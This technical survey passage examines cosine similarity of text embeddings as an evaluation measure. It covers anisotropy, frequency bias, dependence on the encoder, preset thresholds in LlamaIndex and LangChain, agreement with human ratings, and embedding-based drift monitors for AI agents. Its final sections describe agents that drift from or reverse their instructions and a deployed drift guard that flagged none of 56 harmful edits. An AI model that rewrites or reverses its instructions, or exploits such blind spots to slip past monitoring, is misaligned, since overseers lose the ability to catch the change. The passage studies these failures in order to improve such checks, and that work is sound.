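Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If developers keep the embeddings at length one throughout training, stretching an axis would change the lengths and break that constraint. Normalising only after training doesn't fix the problem, because rescaling (3, 1) and (3, −1) to length one leaves their cosine at 0.8. The reply matters for text because contrastive training usually computes its loss from vectors of length one. Bouhsine counts sentence-transformers and CLIP, which embeds images and captions together, among the safe cases.

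His argument contains two mistakes. One is in a figure where he stretches two item vectors by the same matrix and states that their dot product stays the same, which is not true in general. Doubling the first axis and halving the second turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the dot product rises from 0 to 3.75. The dot product of a user and an item does stay the same, because the user's vector changes in the opposite way. This mistake doesn't affect his main claim.

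The gap in his proof is more interesting. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the factors by which a rescaling stretches the k axes. An item b of length one keeps that length only if

Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1)bᵢ² = 0.

Bouhsine concludes that b must be zero on every axis whose factor differs from 1. But stretched axes contribute positive terms and shrunken axes negative ones, and these can cancel. Scaled to length one, the original films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both still have length one, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8.

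The claim holds with an extra condition. The equation must hold for every item at once, so a third film at (1, 0) would force the first factor to be 1, and the other two films would then force the second to be 1 as well. More generally, the items' lists of squared entries must span all k dimensions, which they do when there are at least k items in general position, meaning without any special alignment. Ruling out transformations that also mix the axes, apart from harmless rotations, takes k(k + 1)/2 such items, or about 295,000 for an encoder with 768 dimensions. Encoders trained on millions of texts should meet both conditions, so Bouhsine's conclusion probably holds for them even though his proof fails.

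However, the unit sphere does not fix the level of the scores across training set-ups. The contrastive loss depends only on differences between cosines, divided by the temperature τ. Suppose an encoder fits well at τ = 0.05. Multiplying each of its embeddings by √0.2 and appending √0.8 as an extra coordinate gives vectors that also have length one, and every cosine c becomes 0.2c + 0.8. A right answer at 0.8 and a wrong one at 0.6 move to 0.96 and 0.92. The loss at τ = 0.01 is then the same as the original loss at τ = 0.05, because 0.04/0.01 equals 0.2/0.05. The ranking of all pairs is also unchanged, but two texts that had a cosine of 0 now have one of 0.8.

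Developers choose different temperatures. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* notes that the developers of E5, a widely used encoder, set τ to 0.01. In the paper's test on a standard collection of sentence pairs, 82.6% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 with E5, while people rated the similarity of only 24.5% of them at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bouhsine also writes that sentence-transformer scores "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but this does not follow from his argument. Training on the sphere makes the cosine determinate, but the cosine reflects whatever the training pairs had in common, which may not be their meaning.

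### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The extra number in the construction above gives all the vectors a large shared component, which crowds them into a narrow cone. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between randomly chosen items. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions, this average would be 0, and individual cosines would typically differ from it by about 1/√768, or 0.04. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the word vectors of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, three early language models, occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer.

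A few dimensions can account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

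A large dimension that is constant across tokens raises all the cosines and has little other effect, but one that varies strongly from token to token can determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer and recomputed the cosines. The new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so removing that dimension largely changed which pairs looked most alike.

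Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the models themselves relied on these dimensions, by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring how far the model's word predictions shifted. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions. They correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, neither of which an evaluator wants to measure. Standardising every dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made the cosines match human ratings of word similarity more closely.

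These models had only general training, and contrastive training spreads embeddings out more evenly. You's paper also cites work in which some larger transformers had nearly evenly spread embeddings without contrastive training. But the older findings remain relevant to metrics such as BERTScore, which takes its token vectors from models like BERT.

*Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not being Semantic?* (Fuster Baggetto and Fresno, 2022) argues that anisotropy does not cause the poor match between BERT's embeddings and human judgements, though many researchers had blamed it. *PromptBERT* (2022) came to a similar view by comparing sentence embeddings averaged from the model's input token vectors with those averaged from its last layer. In two of the models, the last-layer embeddings matched human ratings considerably worse than the input embeddings did, but this loss did not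 correspond to the degree of anisotropy.

The construction with the extra number supports the objection. Replacing every cosine c with 0.2c + 0.8 makes the embeddings extremely anisotropic but doesn't change the order of the cosines, so every rank correlation with human ratings stays the same. The results for the six encoders in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* also support it. E5 gave most pairs scores above 0.8 and had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, 0.864, while all-mpnet-base-v2 had the fewest scores above 0.8 and the lowest correlation, 0.813. Anisotropy alone makes the values hard to interpret, but a distortion can change the order only if it affects some pairs more than others.

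### Common words look less similar than they are

Word frequency distorts the scores in this uneven way. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". The researchers computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the word in the two sentences. A threshold of 0.8 best separated the two labels in the training data, and classifying pairs by that threshold matched the experts' labels for about 66% of a separate set.

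The errors were related to word frequency. Zhou and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by how often the word occurred in BERT's training data. In the group with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above the threshold.

Common words tend to have more meanings than rare ones, which could explain their lower cosines without any distortion. Zhou and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of dictionary senses and compared only pairs with the same label. Higher frequency still lowered the cosine. It also did so in a second dataset, in which untrained people had rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10 and many pairs consisted of two different words. The effect is moderate. In the first dataset, frequency alone accounted for about 13% of the variation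 in cosine among pairs with the same meaning.

Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, and the vectors of common words are more scattered. Across 39,621 words, the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing ten occurrences of a word correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a word's vectors spread out while the threshold angle stays the same, a smaller share of them may fall within that angle of another word. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this only for two dimensions and present the rest as a conjecture.

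A single threshold is therefore stricter for common words than for rare ones, at least with BERT's word vectors. Adjusting for frequency does not easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues predicted the human ratings from the cosine, adding word frequency as a predictor raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

### The encoder matters more than the formula

Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance doesn't change how pairs are ranked when all vectors have length one, so Euclidean distance can order pairs better only when lengths differ. There are more formulas for comparing whole collections of texts. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) compared the effects of changing the formula and changing the encoder.

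Franca and Tong generated 1,024 texts with each of 16 text generators and measured how far each collection lay from 1,024 texts taken from the web. They computed MAUVE and three other measures with each of five encoders: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5. Fréchet distance compares bell-shaped distributions fitted to the two sets of embeddings. Energy distance compares the average distance between the sets with the average distance within each. Maximum mean discrepancy makes a similar comparison using a similarity function.

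With the encoder fixed, the four measures ranked the generators almost identically. The Spearman correlations between their rankings ran from 0.922 to 0.997, with a mean of 0.970. Changing the encoder reordered several generators and moved ELF-M from second place to ninth.

The reported correlations somewhat overstate how well the formulas agree on real models, because four of the 16 generators produced deliberate nonsense, such as the most common words in a repeating list. If those four always ranked last in the same order, a correlation of ρ among the 12 real models would become 1 − 0.42(1 − ρ) among all 16. Two formulas with no correlation on the real models would still reach 0.58. The formulas still agree well under this assumption, since the lowest reported correlation of 0.922 corresponds to about 0.81 among the real models, and the mean of 0.970 to about 0.93.

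Franca and Tong also whitened the embeddings before measuring distances, rescaling them so that the reference texts varied equally in all directions. This removes much of the anisotropy, so anisotropy alone can't explain why the encoders disagree. The encoders evidently preserve different features of the texts. Because these distances are between collections of texts, the experiment doesn't show how much encoders disagree about individual pairs.

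Two encoders can rank the same pairs of texts differently. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark that matches idioms across languages, scored 18,785 pairs with two encoders and found a rank correlation of 0.784 between their scores. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* compared sentence pairs two at a time and counted how often two encoders disagreed about which pair was more similar. The disagreement rate ranged from 8.0% to 14.8%, depending on the encoders.

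### Carrying a threshold from one encoder to another

Disagreements about order affect a minority of comparisons, but a fixed threshold can fail almost completely. The table gives results from *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* for 1,379 sentence pairs. The third column is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8, and the last column is the same share after a correction described below.

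| Encoder | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Truly similar among these | Truly similar after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| E5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

If an evaluator set a threshold of 0.8 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and later replaced the encoder with gte-base, the check would go from accepting about one pair in six to accepting five in six. Only 29.0% of the accepted pairs would be truly similar, barely more than the 24.5% if every pair were accepted. Nothing in the software would indicate a fault, because the new encoder ranks pairs slightly better than the old one. The preset thresholds that Frias found in widely used packages carry this risk whenever users can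 choose the encoder.

The correction in the last column translates each encoder's cosines into the scale of the human ratings. For a cosine s, the simplest version is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where a and b are two numbers fitted separately for each encoder on 5,749 other rated pairs. The value of a determines how far the formula stretches the encoder's narrow band of scores, and b determines where the middle of the band falls. After this step, a threshold of 0.8 selects pairs of nearly the same quality with all six encoders.

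The corrected scale still depends on the ratings used to correct it. On two other datasets, where people had rated pairs under different instructions, the corrected scores no longer matched the ratings, although scores from different encoders remained comparable with one another. A safety threshold would require ratings of safety rather than general similarity.

The formula also increases with the cosine, so it never changes the order of two pairs. If an encoder places "Give the drug" closer to "Withhold the drug" than to a harmless paraphrase, every such correction preserves the mistake, and any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the reversal. A new encoder may make this mistake with different pairs. An evaluator who changes encoders therefore has to reset the threshold using labelled pairs and count the dangerous errors again, even if the new encoder correlates better overall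 with human ratings.

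## How closely do distances follow human ratings of similarity?

Developers usually compare an encoder with human judgments on semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks, where raters score how close two sentences are in meaning. The scale typically runs from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), and the encoder's score is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and its cosine similarities.

### Ratings of sentence pairs

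Encoders do very well on this task in English. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) asked new annotators to rate sentence pairs from existing STS datasets, then correlated both the new ratings and the cosine similarities from 13 encoders with the datasets' original scores. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100.

| Language | Human annotators | Best encoder | Encoders above the annotators |
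|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1 | 88.5 | 11 of 13 |
| Russian | 58.7 | 69.5 | 9 of 13 |
| Arabic | 67.5 | 40.9 | 0 of 13 |

Even the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 83.5 in English, but it scored only 6.2 in Arabic. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the best encoder in English, scored 38.0 in Arabic. Close agreement with human ratings in one language therefore doesn't show that an encoder will agree with them in another.

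An encoder can beat the annotators without judging similarity better than people do, because both are measured by their agreement with the original scores. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that models can do well by reproducing regular patterns in a dataset's labels. The new annotators were also at a disadvantage because detailed guidelines for many of the datasets are not public, and El Assadi and colleagues had to write instructions based on the original papers.

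The samples are small, with 30 to 50 pairs per STS dataset. Two annotators rated the English pairs and one rated the pairs in each other language. All were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. A correlation of 0.831 on a single set of 50 pairs would have a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.90, which includes the best encoder's 0.885. The English figure is more precise because it averages four datasets, but a gap of five points is still weak evidence that encoders outperform people. The Arabic gap is harder to attribute to chance, although it depends on one annotator and one dataset. Even with only 30 pairs, the interval around the annotator's 0.675 would be about 0.42 to 0.83, and its upper end is just above the best encoder's score.

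The result also depends on how hard the pairs are. Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022), in *Neural Embeddings for Text*, measured how often a pair labelled dissimilar by people got a higher cosine than a pair labelled similar. Subtracting this error rate from 1 gives the AUC. On an STS test set without the pairs of middling similarity, all-mpnet-base-v2 had an AUC of 0.97. On the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of possible paraphrases, its AUC was 0.78. The dissimilar pairs had an average cosine of 0.33 in the STS set but 0.71 in the paraphrase corpus, where even sentences with different meanings tend to be about the same thing. The best of the five encoders scored 0.98 and 0.79.

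The figures from the paraphrase corpus are the better guide for an evaluator who checks rewrites, because nearly every rewrite has the same topic as the original.

### Votes on short descriptions

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, studied how 151 pairs of players came to agree on names for abstract shapes. They wanted to use cosines to measure how alike the players' descriptions were, so they first checked these distances against human judgments. Raters saw two pairs of descriptions and chose the pair that was more similar in meaning, or said that both pairs were equally similar.

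OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002 matched 83.6% of the human judgements on 1,447 comparisons. Sentence-BERT matched 66.1%, and a version of CLIP that Ji and colleagues had trained further on such shapes matched 64.8%. The judgements came from 31 raters, and most comparisons received a single vote.

The scoring rule may have produced much of this apparently large difference between encoders. When a rater answered "equally similar", Ji and colleagues counted the encoder as correct if its two cosines differed by less than 0.1. An encoder whose cosines lie close together meets this condition almost automatically, while one that orders the pairs just as well may fail it because its cosines are more spread out.

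In a second analysis in the same paper, Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a separate regression for each encoder to predict the raters' answers from the difference in cosine, so the spread of the cosines no longer mattered. They compared the regressions by expected log predictive density, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers people chose. The regression for ada-002 scored only 5.1 higher than the one for Sentence-BERT. Over 1,447 comparisons, that means it assigned the human answer a probability about 0.4% higher on average, in relative terms. By comparison, two predictors that are right 83.6% and 66.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and always state exactly that confidence, would differ by about 280 over the same number of comparisons. The two encoders therefore seem to have predicted the raters' answers about equally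 well.

The cosines followed human judgement in this study, with the probability of a vote for a pair rising reliably with its cosine. But the texts were short descriptions of shapes, and partners who agreed on a name also began to use the same words. Ji and colleagues found a similar trend when they measured only lexical overlap, so the partners' growing agreement does not show whether the cosine captured anything beyond shared words.

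### Preferences between summaries

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compares five commercial encoders with four older measures that match words or characters. One of its tests uses summaries that people had rated for quality and compared in pairs. It checks whether the similarity between a summary and its source predicts the ratings, and whether people preferred the summary closer to the source.

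OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored highest, at 0.682. All the encoders beat all four older measures. The weakest encoder scored 0.648, while the best older measure, BM25, a word-matching score from search engines, reached 0.591. The score combines correlations and the accuracy of predicted choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.682 doesn't mean the encoder agreed with people 68.2% of the time.

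Word overlap scored higher than the best encoders on a test Goel and colleagues call information sensitivity. They inserted irrelevant passages into long documents or removed parts of them, and gave the highest score to measures whose similarity fell linearly with the amount of change. Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either, scored 0.905, while the best encoders scored 0.794.

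This result is weak evidence about agreement with people, because the test involves no human judgements and its standard favours measures that count words. If a text has 100 different words and someone deletes 30 of them, its Jaccard similarity to the original is 0.70, whether the deleted words were a digression or the main warning. A reader would care which it was, so a measure that followed human judgement closely could do badly on this test.

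A third test has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues required a document with typos or synonyms to be closer to the original than a summary is, and a document with negated or altered facts to be farther away than the summary. The best encoder met these conditions for 31.9% of the texts and text-embedding-3-small for 1.1%, while a simple count of character edits reached 33.3%. The low figures show that encoders often place altered documents very close to the original. But Goel and colleagues chose the required order themselves, and a person asked about overall similarity might well find a long article with one false sentence more similar to the original than a three-line summary.

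### Teachers' judgements of ideas

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested distances on longer texts about the same subject, with experts as judges. They wanted to know whether language models that comment on pupils' work express the same ideas as experienced teachers.

For the mathematical reasoning task, 11 mathematics teachers read four transcripts of middle-school lessons and wrote notes about what the pupils' remarks showed about their understanding. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced two sets of notes per transcript. For the essay feedback task, 32 English teachers and four language models commented on 18 pupils' essays. The texts in both tasks averaged about 140 words.

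Nam and colleagues showed an expert three texts about the same lesson or essay and asked which was the most different, because people find it hard to give consistent ratings on a scale. They had worked out with teachers beforehand that the notes should be compared by their underlying ideas and the feedback by what the pupil should change. The instructions told the experts to ignore style, tone and length. Ten mathematics educators made 640 of these choices and seven English teachers made 458.

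An encoder can't answer such a question directly, so Nam and colleagues turned its cosines into probabilities. Their formula for three texts A, B and C amounts to

P(A is the odd one out) = cos(B, C) / [cos(A, B) + cos(A, C) + cos(B, C)].

The more similar B and C are, the more likely A is to be the odd one out. They then measured how far these probabilities, q, lay from the experts' choices, p, with the Hellinger distance:

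H = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The score is 0 if the probabilities match the experts' choices exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, answered the odd-one-out question directly, five times for each set of three texts.

| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU (matching word sequences) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
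| 16 encoders | 0.650 to 0.653 | 0.481 to 0.490 |
| BERTopic (matching topics) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On mathematical reasoning, all 16 encoders did no better than assigning each text a probability of one third. On essay feedback, they were barely better than guessing and worse than BLEU. GPT-4.1 came closest to the experts in both tasks, but it had trouble with the cases the experts found difficult. On the hard reasoning cases, it agreed with the experts' choice 35% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The range reflects two different sets of figures in the paper.

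### What the formula does to bunched cosines

The formula makes the encoders look worse than they are, because it gives almost uniform probabilities whenever the three cosines are close together. Suppose the cosine is 0.90 between B and C, 0.85 between A and B, and 0.80 between A and C. The encoder clearly ranks A as the odd one out, but the formula gives A a probability of only 0.90/2.55, or 0.353, compared with 0.333 for C and 0.314 for B.

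If the experts chose A, the encoder's order is right and the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √0.353) = 0.637. If they chose B, the encoder's order is completely wrong and the distance is 0.663. Uniform guessing gives 0.650. With cosines like these, an encoder would score close to uniform guessing whether it always agreed with the experts or always gave their choice the lowest probability.

To match GPT-4.1's 0.541 on every set of three, an encoder would have to give the experts' choice a probability of 0.50. This requires the cosine between the two similar texts to equal the sum of the other two, such as 0.8 against 0.4 and 0.4. Most encoders are unlikely to place three notes on the same lesson so far apart. GPT-4.1, by contrast, could give an answer a probability of 1 by repeating it five times.

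In the reasoning data, a single expert most likely judged each set of texts. Guessing gives exactly 0.650 only when all the expert votes on a set go to one text, and Nam and colleagues report no variation around this value.

Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) used a better measure for this purpose in the first version of *IDEAlign*. They scored each pair of texts by the share of sets containing both in which the expert picked the third text as the odd one out. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these scores and each method's similarities. This correlation depends only on order, so it does not penalise bunched cosines.

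| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.360 | 0.373 |
| 16 encoders | −0.071 to 0.133 | 0.195 to 0.563 |
| BERTopic | 0.491 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs from 0 to 1 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.683 | 0.618 |

The evidence that encoders fail to match expert judgements of similarity in mathematical reasoning is solid. No encoder's correlation with those judgements exceeded 0.133, and BLEU did much better than all of them. Noise in the judgements can't explain this, because resampling them produced rankings that correlated at 0.812. The encoders' similarities correlated moderately to highly with one another but not significantly with those of BLEU or GPT-4.1, so the encoders apparently measured a common kind of similarity that differed from the one the teachers judged. Text length doesn't explain the low correlations either.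 Nam and colleagues had to split the notes into sentences for encoders with short input limits, but ada-002 and ModernBERT processed whole notes and still reached only 0.071 and 0.095.

On essay feedback, the later formula hid real agreement. Half of the encoders had a correlation of 0.47 or more, and 14 of the 16 beat BLEU, which had beaten every encoder when Hellinger distance was used. The best encoder, OpenAI's cpt-text-large, reached 0.563, close to GPT-4.1's 0.618 and about the same as the 0.555 GPT-4.1 got when it scored pairs of texts, as an encoder does. Part of GPT-4.1's lead therefore came from answering the same kind of question as the experts. The comparison still slightly favours the encoder, because 0.563 is the best of 16 results.

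Hellinger distance and rank correlation can also disagree when the embeddings are adjusted. One adjustment, keeping only the directions in which the embeddings vary most, improved the encoders' Hellinger distances on essay feedback to between 0.415 and 0.480 but lowered their rank correlations to between 0.07 and 0.16. An evaluator using only the Hellinger distance would have adopted this change despite losing most of the agreement with teachers.

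Nam and colleagues did not establish why the encoders did so much better on feedback. One possibility is that feedback tends to name what the pupil should change, such as grammar or organisation, so different advice uses different words. Two notes on a mathematics lesson can describe the same argument about 10 × 10 in similar words but draw different conclusions about what the pupils understood. GPT-4.1 received instructions on which differences to consider, whereas the encoders received only the texts. The encoders date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better, particularly those that accept an instruction.

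### The rewriting test

Nam and colleagues suspected that the formality of the writing was affecting the encoders' scores. They took the two mathematics notes with the lowest average similarity scores and rewrote them in a more formal style, aiming to keep the content the same. The similarity scores rose by 17% with Sentence-BERT, 23% with ModernBERT, 26% with GPT-2, 68% with MPNet and 82% with MiniLM-L12. GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%.

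Two notes are a small sample, and both were extreme cases, so almost any revision towards more ordinary wording could have raised their scores. The percentages are also hard to compare across encoders, because the largest possible rise depends on the starting value. A cosine of 0.8 can rise by at most 25%, so a rise of 82% is possible only from a lower value, such as 0.4.

The rewriting changed more than the style. Only one of the original notes began with "Students are debating", but both of the new ones did. One rewrite shortened an explanation of how the pupils counted exponents to a remark that they were counting powers of 10. The test shows that rewording can change a cosine a lot while the main ideas stay much the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of formality from that of shared phrases.

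### Similarity is not quality

Even a distance that matched people's ratings of similarity perfectly might not measure how good a text is. Vasilyev and Bohannon tested the same encoders on STS and on SummEval, a collection of 1,700 machine-written summaries of 100 documents. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the document, fluency and relevance. These are the Spearman correlations for the three encoders that scored above 0.8 on STS:

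| Encoder | STS | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.820 | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.112 | 0.236 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.834 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.097 | 0.278 |
| SGPT-5.8B | 0.857 | 0.232 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.318 |

The highest correlation with coherence was 0.232, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Correlations were highest for relevance, as expected, because a summary that covers a document's main points shares much of its content. The encoder with the highest STS score had the lowest correlations with consistency and fluency. Three encoders are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that a higher STS score doesn't guarantee a better measure of quality.

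Comparing a summary with its source can reveal coherence and fluency only indirectly, because both are properties of the summary itself. For example, shuffling the sentences of a good summary makes it incoherent but leaves its topic and vocabulary unchanged. Distance from the source can also reward a failure to summarise, since a copy of the whole article has a cosine of 1 with it.

These correlations may understate how well distances can compare summaries of the same document. Vasilyev and Bohannon pooled summaries of 100 documents, and summaries of some documents may have higher cosines than summaries of others, regardless of quality. The preference data in SAGE include choices between two summaries of the same text, which avoids this source of noise, but even there encoders had only a moderate advantage over word matching.

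### Drift between successive outputs

Researchers also use embedding distances to follow an AI agent over time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines the reasoning drift of an agent i at round t as

Dᵢ(t) = d(yᵢ(t), yᵢ(t − 1)),

where yᵢ(t) is the agent's output in that round and d is a distance that in practice comes from embeddings. The paper treats persistently high drift as a sign of unstable reasoning. It also points out that low drift can accompany convergence on a false belief, when agents reinforce one another's confidence. A group of agents that all repeat the same wrong dose would have almost no drift.

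Comparing only successive outputs can also miss a gradual change. If each output has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the one before, the angle between them is about 8 degrees. Ten such steps in the same direction add up to 81 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the first output and the last is only 0.15, but the drift score stays at 0.01 throughout. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent still follows its original task should compare each output with the starting point as well.

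Model outputs vary somewhat even without any long-term change. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs reached 1.0 at a temperature of 0.7 and was as low as 0.09 at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The paper argues that researchers need a baseline for this variation before they can tell whether a remedy reduces drift or only hides it.

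Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, estimates how soon larger changes appear. He defines agent drift as the progressive degradation of an agent's behaviour and counts it as detectable when his Agent Stability Index falls below 0.85. Across 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Changes in meaning appeared earliest and affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions. The index's decline accelerated from 0.08 points per 50 interactions in the first 100 interactions to 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400.

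These figures come from a simulation, so they don't show that people supervising a deployed agent would notice a change at the same point. To test that, supervisors would need to read outputs from early and late in real workflows, without seeing the index, and judge whether the agent was still doing its job.

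## Do distances notice a small edit that reverses an instruction?

An agent that rewrites its instructions can drift from them gradually or reverse one in a single step. For example, changing "Withhold" to "Administer" and "from" to "to" reverses the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" but leaves nine of its eleven words in place. The paraphrase "Anyone complaining of a tight chest must not receive the trial medication" leads to the same decision as the original but shares only "the" and "chest" with it. The word-level Jaccard similarity to the original is 9/13, or 0.69, for the reversal and 2/21, or 0.10, for the paraphrase.

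Frias argues that this asymmetry comes from how people write. They negate or weaken a statement by inserting or swapping a word or two, but they replace nearly all the words when they restate it in full. In his test texts, the average Jaccard similarity with the original was about 0.72 for naturally written reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Wording therefore raises the cosine for the reversal and lowers it for the paraphrase, while meaning has the opposite effect. A check based on the cosine works only if meaning affects it more than wording does.

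### A deployed check that caught nothing

The drift guard that Frias audited raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. He tested it on two sets of examples, with a total of 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewrites. The first set had 26 edits and 5 rewrites. The second had 30 edits and 10 rewrites, and was written in a separate session without access to the first set or his code.

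The guard flagged nothing. Cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the harmful edits and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the faithful rewrites. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.9608.

A stricter threshold would have helped very little. Even the best threshold for each set, chosen with the answers known, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second. On the second set the AUC was 0.267, with a 95% interval of 0.110 to 0.438, so the faithful rewrites tended to lie farther from their originals than the harmful edits did. The AUC varied with the kind of edit:

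| Kind of edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened obligation had a higher cosine similarity to the original than every faithful rewrite. Each figure comes from only a handful of edits, but the order of the edit types makes sense because swapping "must" for "should" or "mg" for "g" barely changes the text, whereas deleting a constraint removes several words. Negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, was not the worst case here.

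### The thresholds in shipped software

Frias found preset thresholds in packages including LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models. By default, LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and LangChain discards a document as redundant at 0.95. Some caches reuse a stored answer when a new question reaches 0.8. Frias found 36 possible checks of this kind through a keyword search, read the code of 11, and confirmed that nine were real, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. He does not estimate how common such checks are, because he did not sample software systematically.

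He then tried five of these thresholds with nine encoder configurations on two tasks, for a total of 90 combinations. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely above chance, and the highest was 0.700. At its default setting, the answer grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases, the redundancy filter discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept.

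The test pairs were hard because all of them concerned the same matter. A cache that mostly compares unrelated questions would do better overall, but it would still make errors on reversals. The developers' own tests could not have revealed these errors, because none of the four test suites that Frias examined contained two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

### Separating the wording from the decision

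These failures could mean that embeddings hold no information about reversals, or that wording drowns it out. To find out which, Frias built a test of discriminant validity in which wording and decision vary independently. Each original text, or anchor, has four variants. For the instruction about chest tightness, they might be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from every participant who mentions chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must not receive the trial medication |
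| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must still receive the trial medication |

Within each column, both variants share the same proportion of words with the anchor. The two tasks were judging whether two hypotheses differ and judging whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten anchors, and there were 80 pairs in total. Frias matched the word overlap without running an encoder, so the choice of texts could not favour any encoder. The nine configurations came from seven encoders, some of which he ran with more than one setting.

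With overlap matched, the AUCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. A test set written in the natural way would instead compare the bottom left cell with the top right one. The same configurations would then seem to get reversals almost perfectly backwards, with an AUC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the others.

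The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, did even better when the test compared complete reversals with paraphrases and both shared about 72% of their words with the anchor. They scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second. A test set that doesn't match word overlap therefore greatly exaggerates how poorly embeddings detect reversals. Such a set misled Frias for a while. He had found that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons, but once he matched the overlap, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36.

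The drift guard's own encoder scored near chance, at 0.535 and 0.440. The guard shortens its vectors to 256 numbers, but full-length vectors also scored near chance, at 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening does not explain the low scores.

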